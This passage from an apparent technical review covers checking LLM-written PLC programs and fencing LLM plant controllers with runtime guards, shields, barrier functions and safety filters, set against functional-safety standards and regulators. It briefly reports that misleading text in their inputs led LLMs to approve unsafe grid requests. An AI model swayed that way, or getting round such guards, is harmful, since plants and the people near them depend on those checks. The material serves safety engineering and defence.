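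The opposite error, in which a proved program fails, is more dangerous. The three failures among the proved programs appear to come from a single program, which controls a gripper that must release a workpiece onto a receiver. An input called X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece, but the LLM treated it as a signal that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for X22 before opening the gripper, but X22 could turn on only after the gripper opened. As a result, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the three cases.

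The formal rules contained the same misreading. Two of them linked the opening of the gripper to X22, so the program satisfied them. The teams at GSI had reduced this risk by having different people write the requirements, write the program and verify it.

The checker also missed the deadlock because it let every input take any value. In its model, X22 could turn on at any time, even with the gripper closed. This assumption is conservative when checking that something never happens, but it can make a task appear able to finish when the task depends on a signal that will never arrive. Checking whether the task can actually finish requires a model of the plant.

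### Translating requirements into logic

Plant engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formulas. LLMs can help, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if exactly the same behaviours satisfy it and the reference formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also measures whether each generated formula has valid syntax, can be satisfied, and is not trivially true.

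A formula can pass those three basic checks and still be wrong. Take the requirement "once the high-level switch comes on, keep the valve closed until an operator presses Reset". The obvious translation is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{High} \rightarrow (\text{Closed}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{Reset})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", and in standard temporal logic it requires that Reset eventually comes. The formula is therefore too strict, because it rejects a run in which nobody presses Reset and the valve stays safely closed. It is also too weak. If Reset is on, the "until" part is already satisfied, so a program may open the valve whenever someone holds the button down, even in a full tank. A better version is

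$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{High} \rightarrow (\text{Closed}\;\mathbf{W}\;(\text{Reset} \land \lnot\,\text{High}))\big)$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ allows the valve to stay closed forever. The two-line interlock satisfies this version.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested how well general-purpose LLMs translate written requirements into temporal logic. Six LLMs each translated 15 requirements of varying difficulty, drawn from seven real specification documents, five times. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand and concluded that LLMs without special training perform well enough to be useful assistants. In earlier work they cite, a specially trained model reached 46.4% accuracy on a related logic, while an LLM given only a few examples reached 2%.

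A plant engineer who doesn't know temporal logic will find it difficult to judge the resulting formula. Newcomb and Ochoa had each LLM explain which part of the sentence corresponded to which part of the formula. They also recommend drawing the formula as a timeline. The explanations may help, but an LLM can repeat its mistake in its explanation. In the gripper example, the explanations that came with the rules also described X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready.

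Restricted English is a safer alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe an extension to PLCverif that accepts sentences such as "the valve has not been open for more than N consecutive cycles" and translates them automatically. The engineer can read the rule directly but still has to choose the right N.

### Rules that hold vacuously and rules that conflict

A rule holds *vacuously* if its condition never occurs, like the earlier rule about a fault latch that could never come on. Liu and colleagues classed ten of the 101 rules in the original Agents4PLC benchmark as trivial because each relied on an assertion that was missing from the reference program.

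Whether a formula is vacuous can depend on the program, so engineers cannot find every vacuous case by checking the formula alone. They can have the model checker look for a run of the program in which the condition occurs.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose an engineer writes two rules for the coking refinery, "low flow means 500" and "a fault means 2,500", and forgets to specify which takes priority. No program can satisfy both when both alarms are on, so the checker will always find a violation. A program could still meet the 80% threshold, so the tests might not reveal the conflict.

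The engineer might remove the violation by assuming that the two alarms never occur together. The proof would then succeed, but it would exclude the case that caused the problem. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them, so every rule holds vacuously.

Conflicts occur in human-written programs too. Chang and Khan obtained 275 rules from the people who wrote 30 programs, and the original programs broke two of them. One program let an operator set a capacity below the number of items already counted. Another allowed the limit for the most serious alarm to be lower than that for the ordinary alarm.

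### A tank that never overflows

Suppose a checker has proved that the controller obeys a correct rule that the tank's level must never rise above 4.0 m. A pump draws 0.015 cubic metres per second from the bottom of the tank. If the level falls below 0.3 m, the pump sucks in air, which damages it.

A controller that never opens the inlet obeys the rule. Starting from 3.0 m, the tank level falls by 0.45 m per minute and reaches 0.3 m after six minutes. The shift still has a robustness margin of 1.0 m, because the level never rises above 3.0 m. An engineer who chose controllers by this margin would prefer those that keep the level low.

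Adding a rule for the pump solves only part of the problem:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{PumpOn} \rightarrow h > 0.3\big)$$

A controller can satisfy this rule by never running the pump, so the engineer also needs a rule about how much liquid the tank must supply. A controller might satisfy all three rules by switching the pump on and off every few seconds, which could wear out the motor. Each new rule excludes one kind of bad behaviour, but no formal check can show that the list of rules is complete.

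Kim and colleagues measured task completion separately from safety for a similar reason. Programs from GPT-4o, an old model, completed only 1% of cases on medium-difficulty tasks that involved moving workpieces. No safety violations occurred in the cases that ran, so the programs would have looked excellent if only safety had been measured.

Engineers can look for missing rules by planting faults in a program and checking which ones break no rule, as in the K-ESBMC study. These faults show behaviours that the rules don't constrain. Someone who knows the plant must then decide which of those behaviours are dangerous.

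### Do cheaper proofs close these gaps?

AI has recently made formal proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with code for the proof checker Lean. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) provides instructions that anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

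This mainly narrows the gap left by unfinished proofs. For example, the proof by induction for the swapped tank program failed with $k = 1$ because nothing excluded an impossible starting state. An AI could suggest the missing fact that Trip is always on if the valve has just been open with the switch on. With this fact added to the rule, the induction succeeds with $k = 1$. The engineer doesn't have to trust the AI, because the checker verifies the added fact together with the rule. AI could also write the missing translation for timers, but someone would have to check it carefully.

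Easier proofs also reduce the reliance on sampled tests when the controller is a readable program, so they help much more with generated PLC code than with an LLM that issues commands directly.

A formal check can pass even when the rule it checks is misstated, and Lean proofs in mathematics show a similar problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-written Lean code contains important evidence, but readers need to run some tests on it first. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the article counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the Lean proofs are correct for the statements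 they contain.

Quick proofs can still help engineers find mistakes in their rules. Two people could separately translate a requirement into a formula, then use a checker to search for a behaviour that satisfies only one of the two. Engineers could also check whether the rules ever allow the pump to run with the level below 0.3 m and, if they do, get an example within seconds. Most plant engineers would recognise a bad example more easily than an error in a formula.

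Making proofs easier to produce helps least with hazards missing from the specification. An AI might suggest hazards that the engineers overlooked, but a proof cannot confirm that none remain. Specifications are also harder to check for a plant than in mathematics. Mathematicians can compare the Lean code with a conjecture that others stated decades ago, but a new plant may have no earlier statement to compare the rules with.

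## Can a runtime guard make safety independent of the controller?

The checks described so far try to verify the controller, or the code or plans it generates. Engineers can instead leave the controller unverified and put a *runtime guard* between it and the plant. The guard is a small trusted component that checks every command and replaces any that fails. If it approves a command only when a known backup action would still keep the plant safe afterwards, the plant stays safe whatever the controller generates, and engineers don't need to list the controller's possible outputs.

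Simulating a command on the digital twin can show that it causes no violation within the simulated time, but the plant may still end up in a state where no later action can prevent one.

### A proof that leaves out the controller

For the tank, the backup action is to close the inlet valve. Suppose that the effective cross-section may be as low as 1.8 square metres, that the outlet may be blocked, and that the valve takes up to 10 seconds to move, during which the old flow may continue. Let $h$ be the level and $q$ the flow through the valve at the moment of a decision. Closing the valve is still enough to prevent an overflow if

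$$h + \frac{10\,q}{1.8} \le 4.0$$

$S$ is the set of states that satisfy this. A set is *invariant* under a control law if the plant, once inside the set, never leaves it. *Uncertainty-aware* versions of the definition, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), require the plant to stay inside under every disturbance within stated limits.

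When the controller proposes a new inflow $u$, the guard approves it only if

$$h + \frac{10\max(q,u) + 60\,u}{1.8} \le 4.0$$

The numerator allows for 10 seconds at the larger of the two flows, 50 more seconds at $u$, and another 10 at $u$ in case the guard has to close the valve at the next decision. If the command fails the test or no command arrives, the guard closes the valve.

The proof is by induction over decisions:

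1. The tank starts in $S$, for instance with the valve closed and the level below 4.0 m.
2. If the tank is in $S$ and the guard approves $u$, the level stays below the limit for the next minute, with enough room left to close the valve. The tank is therefore still in $S$ at the next decision.
3. If the tank is in $S$ and the guard closes the valve, the definition of $S$ ensures that the level stays within the limit. The flow then drops to zero, so the tank is again in $S$.

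Every possible controller output falls under step 2 or step 3, so the proof holds whether the controller is an LLM, a formula or a random number generator. The proof remains valid if the LLM is replaced with a new version, but might not if the valve is replaced.

For full inflow, $u$ is 0.02 and the level can rise by $70 \times 0.02 / 1.8 = 0.78$ m. The guard can therefore approve full inflow only at 3.22 m or below. If the gauge can read up to 0.02 m too low, the limit drops to 3.20 m. With a cross-section of exactly 2.0 square metres, an instant valve and a perfect gauge, the limit would be 3.40 m.

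### Four ways to build a guard

The *Simplex architecture* pairs an advanced controller with a simple, verified one and switches to the simple one when safety is at risk. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to keep the plant safe or bring it back to safety, not do the advanced controller's job. For the tank, the PLC could check the level on every scan and close the valve at 3.88 m. This limit is much less restrictive than 3.22 m because the PLC can react within milliseconds instead of waiting up to a minute for the next decision. According to the *ADMITBench* paper, an existing variant called *Black-Box Simplex* works with controllers whose internals are unavailable.

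A Simplex system can let the advanced controller act freely only in the region where engineers have proved that the backup works. If they underestimate that region, the system switches to the backup too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce early switching in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by choosing among several backups and computing the region for current conditions. Their system kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults, including when the advanced controller was a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

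A *shield* enforces rules written in temporal logic. Engineers divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and work out where each command could lead from each cell. They mark the cells that break a rule, then any cell where every available command might lead to a marked cell, and repeat until they find no more. During operation, the shield blocks any command that could lead to a marked cell. It can also enforce rules that depend on past events, such as keeping the valve closed after a high-level alarm until an operator presses Reset. To do this, it stores the rule's current stage along with the level. With 401 levels, 21 flows and two stages, the tank has 16,842 cells, which are easy to check. With many variables, the number of cells becomes unmanageable, as it does for a grid of tests.

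Some systems only check whether the next action breaks a rule. Du and Chan describe a "safety chip" for LLM-driven robots that turns users' rules into temporal logic and blocks actions that would violate them. Without the backward calculation, such a monitor can approve a series of legal actions that leads to a state where every available action is illegal.

A *control barrier function* is a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank it can be the remaining distance, $b = 4.0 - h$. The guard requires that this distance never shrink too fast:

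$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

With a blocked outlet and the smallest cross-section, this means $q \le 1.8\,\alpha\,(4.0 - h)$. The guard then picks the permitted inflow closest to the controller's requested inflow. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 per second, the guard permits at most 0.009 cubic metres per second at 3.5 m, and less as the level rises. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, it would permit full inflow until the level is about a centimetre below the limit, and the level could then rise another 11 centimetres because the valve is slow. The barrier function therefore has to include the valve's behaviour, and a working one can be hard to find for a plant with many interacting variables.

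A *predictive safety filter* plans several steps ahead. At each decision, it looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the command the controller proposed, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends in a set of states where the plant can remain indefinitely. If it finds one, it applies the first command. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence it found. A robust version accounts for disturbances by predicting reachable sets instead of single trajectories.

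This table compares the designs for a controller that requests full inflow at 3.5 m, starting with the valve closed:

| Design | What engineers must know about the plant | Computation | Result in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The states from which the backup keeps the plant safe | Hard beforehand, a quick comparison during operation | Full inflow until 3.88 m, then the valve closes |
| Shield | Every possible transition between a finite number of states | A large table beforehand, then a lookup | Permits at most 0.012 m³/s, in steps of 0.001 |
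| Barrier function | How fast the state changes and how commands affect it | A small optimisation at each step | 0.009 m³/s, falling as the level rises |
| Predictive filter | Equations that predict many steps, and a safe final set | A larger optimisation at each step | 0.0129 m³/s |

The last two change a command as little as possible, which usually reduces performance less than switching completely to the backup. However, they need an optimiser that finishes in time, and Jäger and colleagues note that filters can make commands chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a learned predictive filter that needs no explicit plant model and uses much less computation per step. Its safety certificate does not yet cover uncertainty about the system, so it could not replace the tank guard's allowance for the cross-section.

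### Braking a diffusion model along its own path

A runtime guard can keep a generative controller safe but cause it to perform badly. Diffusion models for robots learn from demonstrations and generate short sequences of movements. If the guard moves the robot aside to avoid a person, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, and the model's next movements may be poor.

PACS, the filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by changing only the robot's speed. It turns each chunk into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, it computes the space the robot could occupy if it continued briefly and then stopped along the same path. It also computes where a nearby person could be, given limits on speed, acceleration and measurement error. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise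 it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. For tasks that require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, the filter permits contact below a set impact energy. The safety proof is an induction like the one for the tank.

They tested four combinations of model and task on a real robot arm, with 30 runs each. Without the filter, the arm completed the task in 79% of runs, but it was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and no run was safe throughout. With the filter, it completed the task in 80% of runs and never broke a safety constraint. Alone, 120 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 2.5%. The proof is better evidence if people move no faster than the assumed speed and the sensors locate them accurately enough.

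When the arm had to sort blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with a barrier-function filter. The gap was larger in simulation, where success rates over three tasks averaged 72% with PACS and 4% with the barrier filter. That 4% may be due in large part to the setup. The barrier filter never succeeded on one of the tasks, picking up a can, but in a later study a barrier filter succeeded 47% to 61% of the time on the same task with different obstacles.

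### Choosing among certified samples

That later study is Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), *Certify, Then Select*. Their method, CAST, draws eight chunks from a diffusion model and checks each against a safety certificate. Of those that pass, it executes the one that a separate learned model rates highest. They prove that the executed chunk is safe however bad the ratings are, as long as prediction errors stay within the assumed limits.

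The tests were all simulations. On the can task, the unguarded model broke the rules in up to 73.5% of runs. Across five kinds of rule, CAST completed the task without a violation in 70% to 89% of runs, while an ordinary filter that edits the model's output did so in 37% to 61%. The filter did worst where small corrections had large effects. It kept a quadrotor out of a no-fly zone in every run but made it crash in 56% of them.

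How well can sampling work? If the model generates a certified chunk with probability $\beta$, the chance of at least one among $N$ samples is

$$p_N = 1 - (1-\beta)^N$$

With $\beta$ = 5%, eight samples include a certified chunk 34% of the time, and 90 samples do so 99% of the time. If $\beta$ is zero, no number of samples helps, even if a safe action exists. Moroncelli and Roveda extend this to a series of decisions. As the number of samples grows, the best possible chance of having a certified chunk at every decision approaches either 1 or 0. It approaches 1 only if the model has some chance of generating certified chunks that lead to states where it can do so again.

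An LLM that can sample any token has some chance of producing any correctly formatted command, so in theory this limit doesn't apply to it. In practice, a command with a one-in-a-million probability needs about three million samples, or 69 days at two seconds per reply, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

Too many samples can lower the success rate, because they give bad chunks more chances to get a high rating. On the can task, success fell from 87% with eight samples to 77% with 32. In another test, a zone blocked one of two routes open to a small vehicle. Each certified chunk was safe, but some led to a dead end where the vehicle could only brake. CAST succeeded in 81% of runs with eight samples and 14% with 1,024. A version that simulated the next eight decisions and preferred chunks likely to be followed by other certified chunks reached 99%, but took 10 to 50 times as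 long per decision.

The experiments also show why the backup needs its own proof. In one manipulation task, every run with a violation included a fallback movement that had failed the certificate. None of the 554 runs that used only certified chunks had a violation.

### Language models behind a guard

Runtime guards are still rare for LLMs that control buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling studies, found no LLM that made safety-critical decisions on its own and no prototype with an explicit safety layer.

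Most systems restrict the format of the reply. *Constrained decoding* enforces a format while the model generates text. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and the model draws from the rest. For the tank, the format might permit only a number from 0.000 to 0.020, in steps of 0.001, so the reply is always one of 21 valid commands. But the format permits 0.020 whether the level is 1 m or 3.9 m, so it doesn't prevent an overflow on its own. A strict format can also rule out a good answer. If the most likely reply was "the readings conflict, call an operator", the model has to produce a flow instead, unless the format includes an option to call an operator.

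*ThermoLLM* (2026), a system for heating and cooling five zones of a simulated building, checks the format of each generated reply. If a reply is invalid, the system uses fixed rules instead, whose setpoints always lie within permitted bounds. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), which is for physics laboratories, adds limits on values such as radio-frequency power. These limits protect the equipment but don't ensure that an experiment makes sense. *TwinGridShield* (2026) makes the same distinction for power grids and tests each proposed action on a simulated network.

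A simple calculation can guarantee that a command stays within a limit on the command itself. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), an LLM decides which radio channels should have priority, and a conventional algorithm divides the power among them. That algorithm stays within the power limit whatever the LLM outputs. If the LLM fails, the system continues with its last valid settings. This problem is easier than the tank because one allocation doesn't reduce the options for later ones. In a plant, a command affects what later commands can achieve, so the plant needs an invariant set.

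*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) uses a similar layer in a simulated energy market. If the trades would overload the grid, software scales them all down until voltages and line loads are within limits.

Rosenthal (2026) tested an LLM on a simulated distillation column, which is closer to an industrial plant, in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for the two products, and conventional controllers carried them out. The guard simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine constraints. If a target failed, the guard kept the last one it had approved. The induction proof doesn't apply to this guard, because passing a 30-minute simulation doesn't show that the old target will remain safe.

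The guard blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 534 of these, the main cause was that the required purity of 0.99 was also the upper safety limit. The conventional controller slightly overshot that limit, so the guard blocked even requests for the specified purity. At one operating point, this happened on the first proposal in all 50 runs, and each run ended because there was no previously approved target to use instead. In 221 of the 590 blocks, the guard replaced the specified target with the same target.

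The guard was more useful when the LLM lost track of its specification. Without the guard, the LLM began to adopt the column's current, drifting purity as its new target in six of ten runs. The guard cut the median accumulated error from 6.4 to 0.49. However, it approved the early steps of the drift because each looked safe over 30 minutes. When the LLM later proposed returning to the specification, the guard rejected the change and kept the drifted target. A one-line change to the prompt removed the drift in all ten runs.

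Another arrangement comes from conventional process control. Rosenthal describes the design in Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, as one LLM agent per control loop with a fixed selector that settles conflicts between constraints, whatever the agents output. For the tank, a selector could pass on either the flow the LLM requests or the maximum flow the current level allows, whichever is smaller.

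### Wrong models, shared sensors and late commands

The induction proof depends on the accuracy of its numbers. If the effective cross-section is 1.7 square metres instead of 1.8, full inflow starting at 3.22 m can raise the level to 4.04 m. *Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) warns that a command can satisfy every limit in a dispatch model and still cause a voltage violation while the equipment responds.

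Engineers can use wider ranges, or estimate the reachable sets from recorded data if they have no reliable equations. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a guard that uses such data-based estimates to remove unsafe LLM-generated actions in real time. Both methods still need a justified limit on how much the plant can differ from its digital twin.

A guard also gives little protection if it shares a faulty sensor with the controller. If the tank's gauge sticks at 2.0 m, the LLM requests full inflow and the guard approves it every minute until the tank overflows. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026) measured this effect on a simulated electricity grid with many solar plants. When the controller and the guard used the same falsified data, the guard approved 95% of unsafe requests. A guard that also used independent meters approved 3.1%. Honest mistakes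 in the records can have a similar effect. Xia cites a result for *TwinGridShield* in which unsafe approvals rose to 30% when the recorded capacity of power lines was 20% too high.

The extra readings helped more when the guard used them to check the voltage limit directly. It then let through 8% of unsafe requests, compared with 32% when it combined the readings with the suspect data in one estimate of the grid's state. The rate of false rejections was the same. For the tank, this suggests that the guard should apply its rule separately to the gauge and to an independent pressure sensor, rather than to their average, which would hide half of the error. The guard would then approve an inflow only if both results allow it.

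LLMs in Xia's tests often checked the independent meters without being required to, but misleading text in their inputs led them to approve unsafe requests. The guard should therefore be separate from the LLM, which must not be able to skip the guard or change the guard's inputs.

Late commands can break the proof too, since it assumes a decision every 60 seconds. In the laboratory heater experiment, the slowest reply took 73 seconds. If the PLC kept the inflow full for that long, starting from a level of 3.22 m, and then closed the valve, the level could reach 4.14 m. The guard therefore needs its own clock and must close the valve when the minute is over. A guard that runs an optimiser likewise needs a deadline and a backup that is ready before the calculation starts. PACS averaged 0.2 milliseconds per check, so not every guard has a serious problem with speed.

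### What the guard cannot secure

Safety margins make a guard reject some commands that are safe. If the tank's cross-section really is 2.0 square metres, full inflow is safe up to 3.30 m, but the guard rejects it above 3.22 m. Reducing the command restricts the controller less than rejecting it. At 3.30 m, the guard could still approve 0.018 cubic metres per second, 90% of the request. Xia's guard with independent meters rejected 22% of safe requests, but the test deliberately used only requests close to the voltage limit, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use.

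*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that some false rejections are unavoidable for certain rules about unrestricted outputs, because no algorithm can decide every case. This limit doesn't apply to the tank's rule, because the guard only compares two numbers. The paper also points out that a guard can be perfectly sound and still block everything, which is true for every plant.

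Closing the valve works as a backup because a closed tank can stay as it is. Many plants can't be left alone this way. A reactor may keep heating after its feed stops, so the backup has to keep the coolant flowing, and the proof then depends on a pump and its power supply working. Stopping may also be unsafe when something else is moving. In one of Moroncelli and Roveda's tests with a crossing pedestrian, all 50 contacts happened after the robot had stopped.

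Sometimes no suitable backup exists. Suppose the tank's pump must run continuously, drawing 0.025 cubic metres per second, and needs a level above 0.3 m. The inlet supplies at most 0.02 cubic metres per second, so the level falls whatever the guard does. No invariant set exists between 0.3 and 4.0 m, and only a change to the plant or its rules can keep the level within limits.

A guard also doesn't ensure that the plant does its job. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that its rules hold for any proposal from an LLM, but it doesn't prove that anything good eventually happens. In self-driving, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to reach every checkpoint. Product quality is harder to protect with such a check. Rosenthal's LLM beat a conventional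 predictive controller at bringing the column to its targets from unusual conditions, but its error was about ten times as large when the feed changed during normal operation. A guard that checks only safety could let all of those poor targets through.

A proof that the plant will recover usually has to assume something about the controller, such as that it eventually proposes an acceptable command. Engineers can avoid that assumption by choosing a better backup. If the guard only closes the valve, a pump drawing 0.015 cubic metres per second will eventually run dry. The simple feedback controller described at the start would instead bring the level to about 2.25 m, and its commands would still pass the guard's overflow test. If that controller took over after several rejected commands, the tank would keep supplying the pump whatever the LLM generated.

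## What evidence do safety standards and regulators accept?

A plant owner who wants to run a guarded generative controller has to convince people such as an independent assessor, an insurer or a government inspector that it is safe. In the process industries, most of them work from two standards published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Neither offers a clear way to approve an LLM as safety equipment, but both allow an owner to run one beside safety equipment. Proofs, digital twin tests and guards can all help show that this arrangement is safe.

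### From a hazard to a failure target

The work begins with a hazard analysis, in which a team asks what could go wrong at each point in the plant, why, and how much harm it would do. For each hazard that is too risky, the team defines a *safety function*, an action that brings the plant to a safe state. For the tank, this could be "close a separate shut-off valve when the high-level switch comes on".

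The team then decides how reliable the function must be and gives it a *safety integrity level* (SIL):

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

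The probabilities apply to functions that are needed about once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-off, and the hourly rates apply to those that act more often or all the time. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new edition of IEC 61508, keeps a probability of $10^{-5}$ and an hourly rate of $10^{-9}$ as the lowest targets for any single system.

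Suppose the tank's owner will accept one overflow in 2,000 years. Nobody knows how often the LLM will request full inflow into a nearly full tank with a blocked outlet, so the team assumes that it always does. The tank then depends on its gauge, its inlet valve and the PLC that runs the guard. These are ordinary control equipment, and IEC 61511 does not let a team assume that such equipment fails dangerously less than once in $10^5$ hours, or about 11 years. If the team assumes one failure in ten years, the separate safety system may fail with a probability of at most

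$$\frac{1/2000}{1/10} = 0.005$$

each time the plant needs it, which puts it in SIL 2. The quality of the LLM does not appear in this calculation, so an update to the LLM cannot change the result. The guard's proof doesn't earn the PLC a better figure either, because it covers the guard's logic and not a stuck gauge or a broken valve.

Engineers can show that hardware meets such a target. If the high-level switch fails unnoticed once in 250 years on average and staff test it every year, a failure lasts half a year on average before someone finds it, so the switch is out of order 0.2% of the time. That leaves 0.3% for the rest of the safety system. If staff tested the switch only every five years, it alone would be out of order 1% of the time and would miss the target.

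Software doesn't wear out, but a faulty line of code fails whenever certain conditions occur. IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot estimate the probability of such *systematic* failures. Engineers may still claim to meet the target if they have followed all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling faults. These requirements are based on industry's experience, mostly with software that people can read, so there is little reason to expect the same methods to make an LLM equally reliable.

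### How the standards rate proofs, simulations and tests

The software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Functional testing is "highly recommended" at every level, so a team that doesn't do it must justify the omission. Process simulation is recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Formal proof has no recommendation at SIL 1, is recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and is highly recommended at SIL 4. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 also recommends formal methods for writing requirements. A proof therefore strengthens a safety case but doesn't replace testing.

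Both standards also require independence. The safety system should not share parts with the controller whose errors it must correct, and people should not check their own work. The GSI access system project used three separate teams, following a recommendation in IEC 61511. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on the independence of such checks among the main changes in the coming edition.

Before anyone modifies a safety function, the owner must work out what the change affects and repeat the relevant analysis and tests. The owner can't do this for a rented LLM if the supplier replaces it without notice.

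### Where a language model fits

The main official guidance on learned components in safety equipment is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. According to the report, mature safety standards did not cover AI at the time, and some forbade it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. The report doesn't assign LLMs to a class, but an LLM that samples its commands seems to belong in Class III, since nobody can yet prove much about it or explain its individual decisions.

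ISO/IEC (2024) combines these classes with levels that describe how the AI is used. For the tank they could look like this:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | An LLM decides when to close the shut-off valve |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no such decisions | An LLM diagnoses faults in the high-level switch |
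| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the safety system | An LLM drafts the shut-off program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An LLM sets the inflow, and so affects how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | An LLM writes shift reports on a separate network |

For Class III, only level D has an accepted route. Taken literally, this is a problem even for an LLM that only sets the inflow, because the report's examples of level C include a change in the demand on a safety system. The owner can argue for level D if the guard limits every command and the safety system is good enough for the worst requests the LLM could make, as in the SIL calculation. An assessor might not accept this argument, but they would have specific claims to check.

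Generated safety code is easier to classify. An LLM that drafts a program is at level B, but the finished program is ordinary software, so it should count as Class I regardless of how it was written. The LLM is then a development tool, and IEC 61508 also has requirements for development tools.

The coming edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. According to BSI's page on the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the general part applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to Class III software, although integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition still applies. TS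 22440 will contain requirements in its first part and examples in its third, which was still a committee draft in April 2026. The current IEC 61511 collection (IEC, 2026) still contains the main part from 2016, with an amendment from 2017.

### European law and the cyber agencies

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess any machine that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" for a safety function. The phrase clearly covers a controller that keeps learning during operation, but it is less clear whether it covers an LLM whose parameters no longer change.

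The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying them came into force on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists machinery as a special case, so machine makers need to check further.

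The Act's original text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. If the LLM at a waterworks can cause a flood, it probably meets this definition. If a guard and a separate safety system prevent the flood whatever the LLM does, the owner can reasonably argue that the LLM is not a safety component.

Cybersecurity agencies are more direct. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. The agencies expect LLMs to run mostly on business networks, perhaps using data exported from the plant, while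 simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. Experiments in which an LLM sets valves or heaters therefore go well beyond the uses the agencies consider typical.

CISA's guidance is voluntary and doesn't forbid AI control. The agency recommends limiting AI's active control of the plant when no person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. It also advises owners to ask suppliers for the right to switch AI features off, and to keep operators practised at running the plant without AI.

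### From the twin to automatic control

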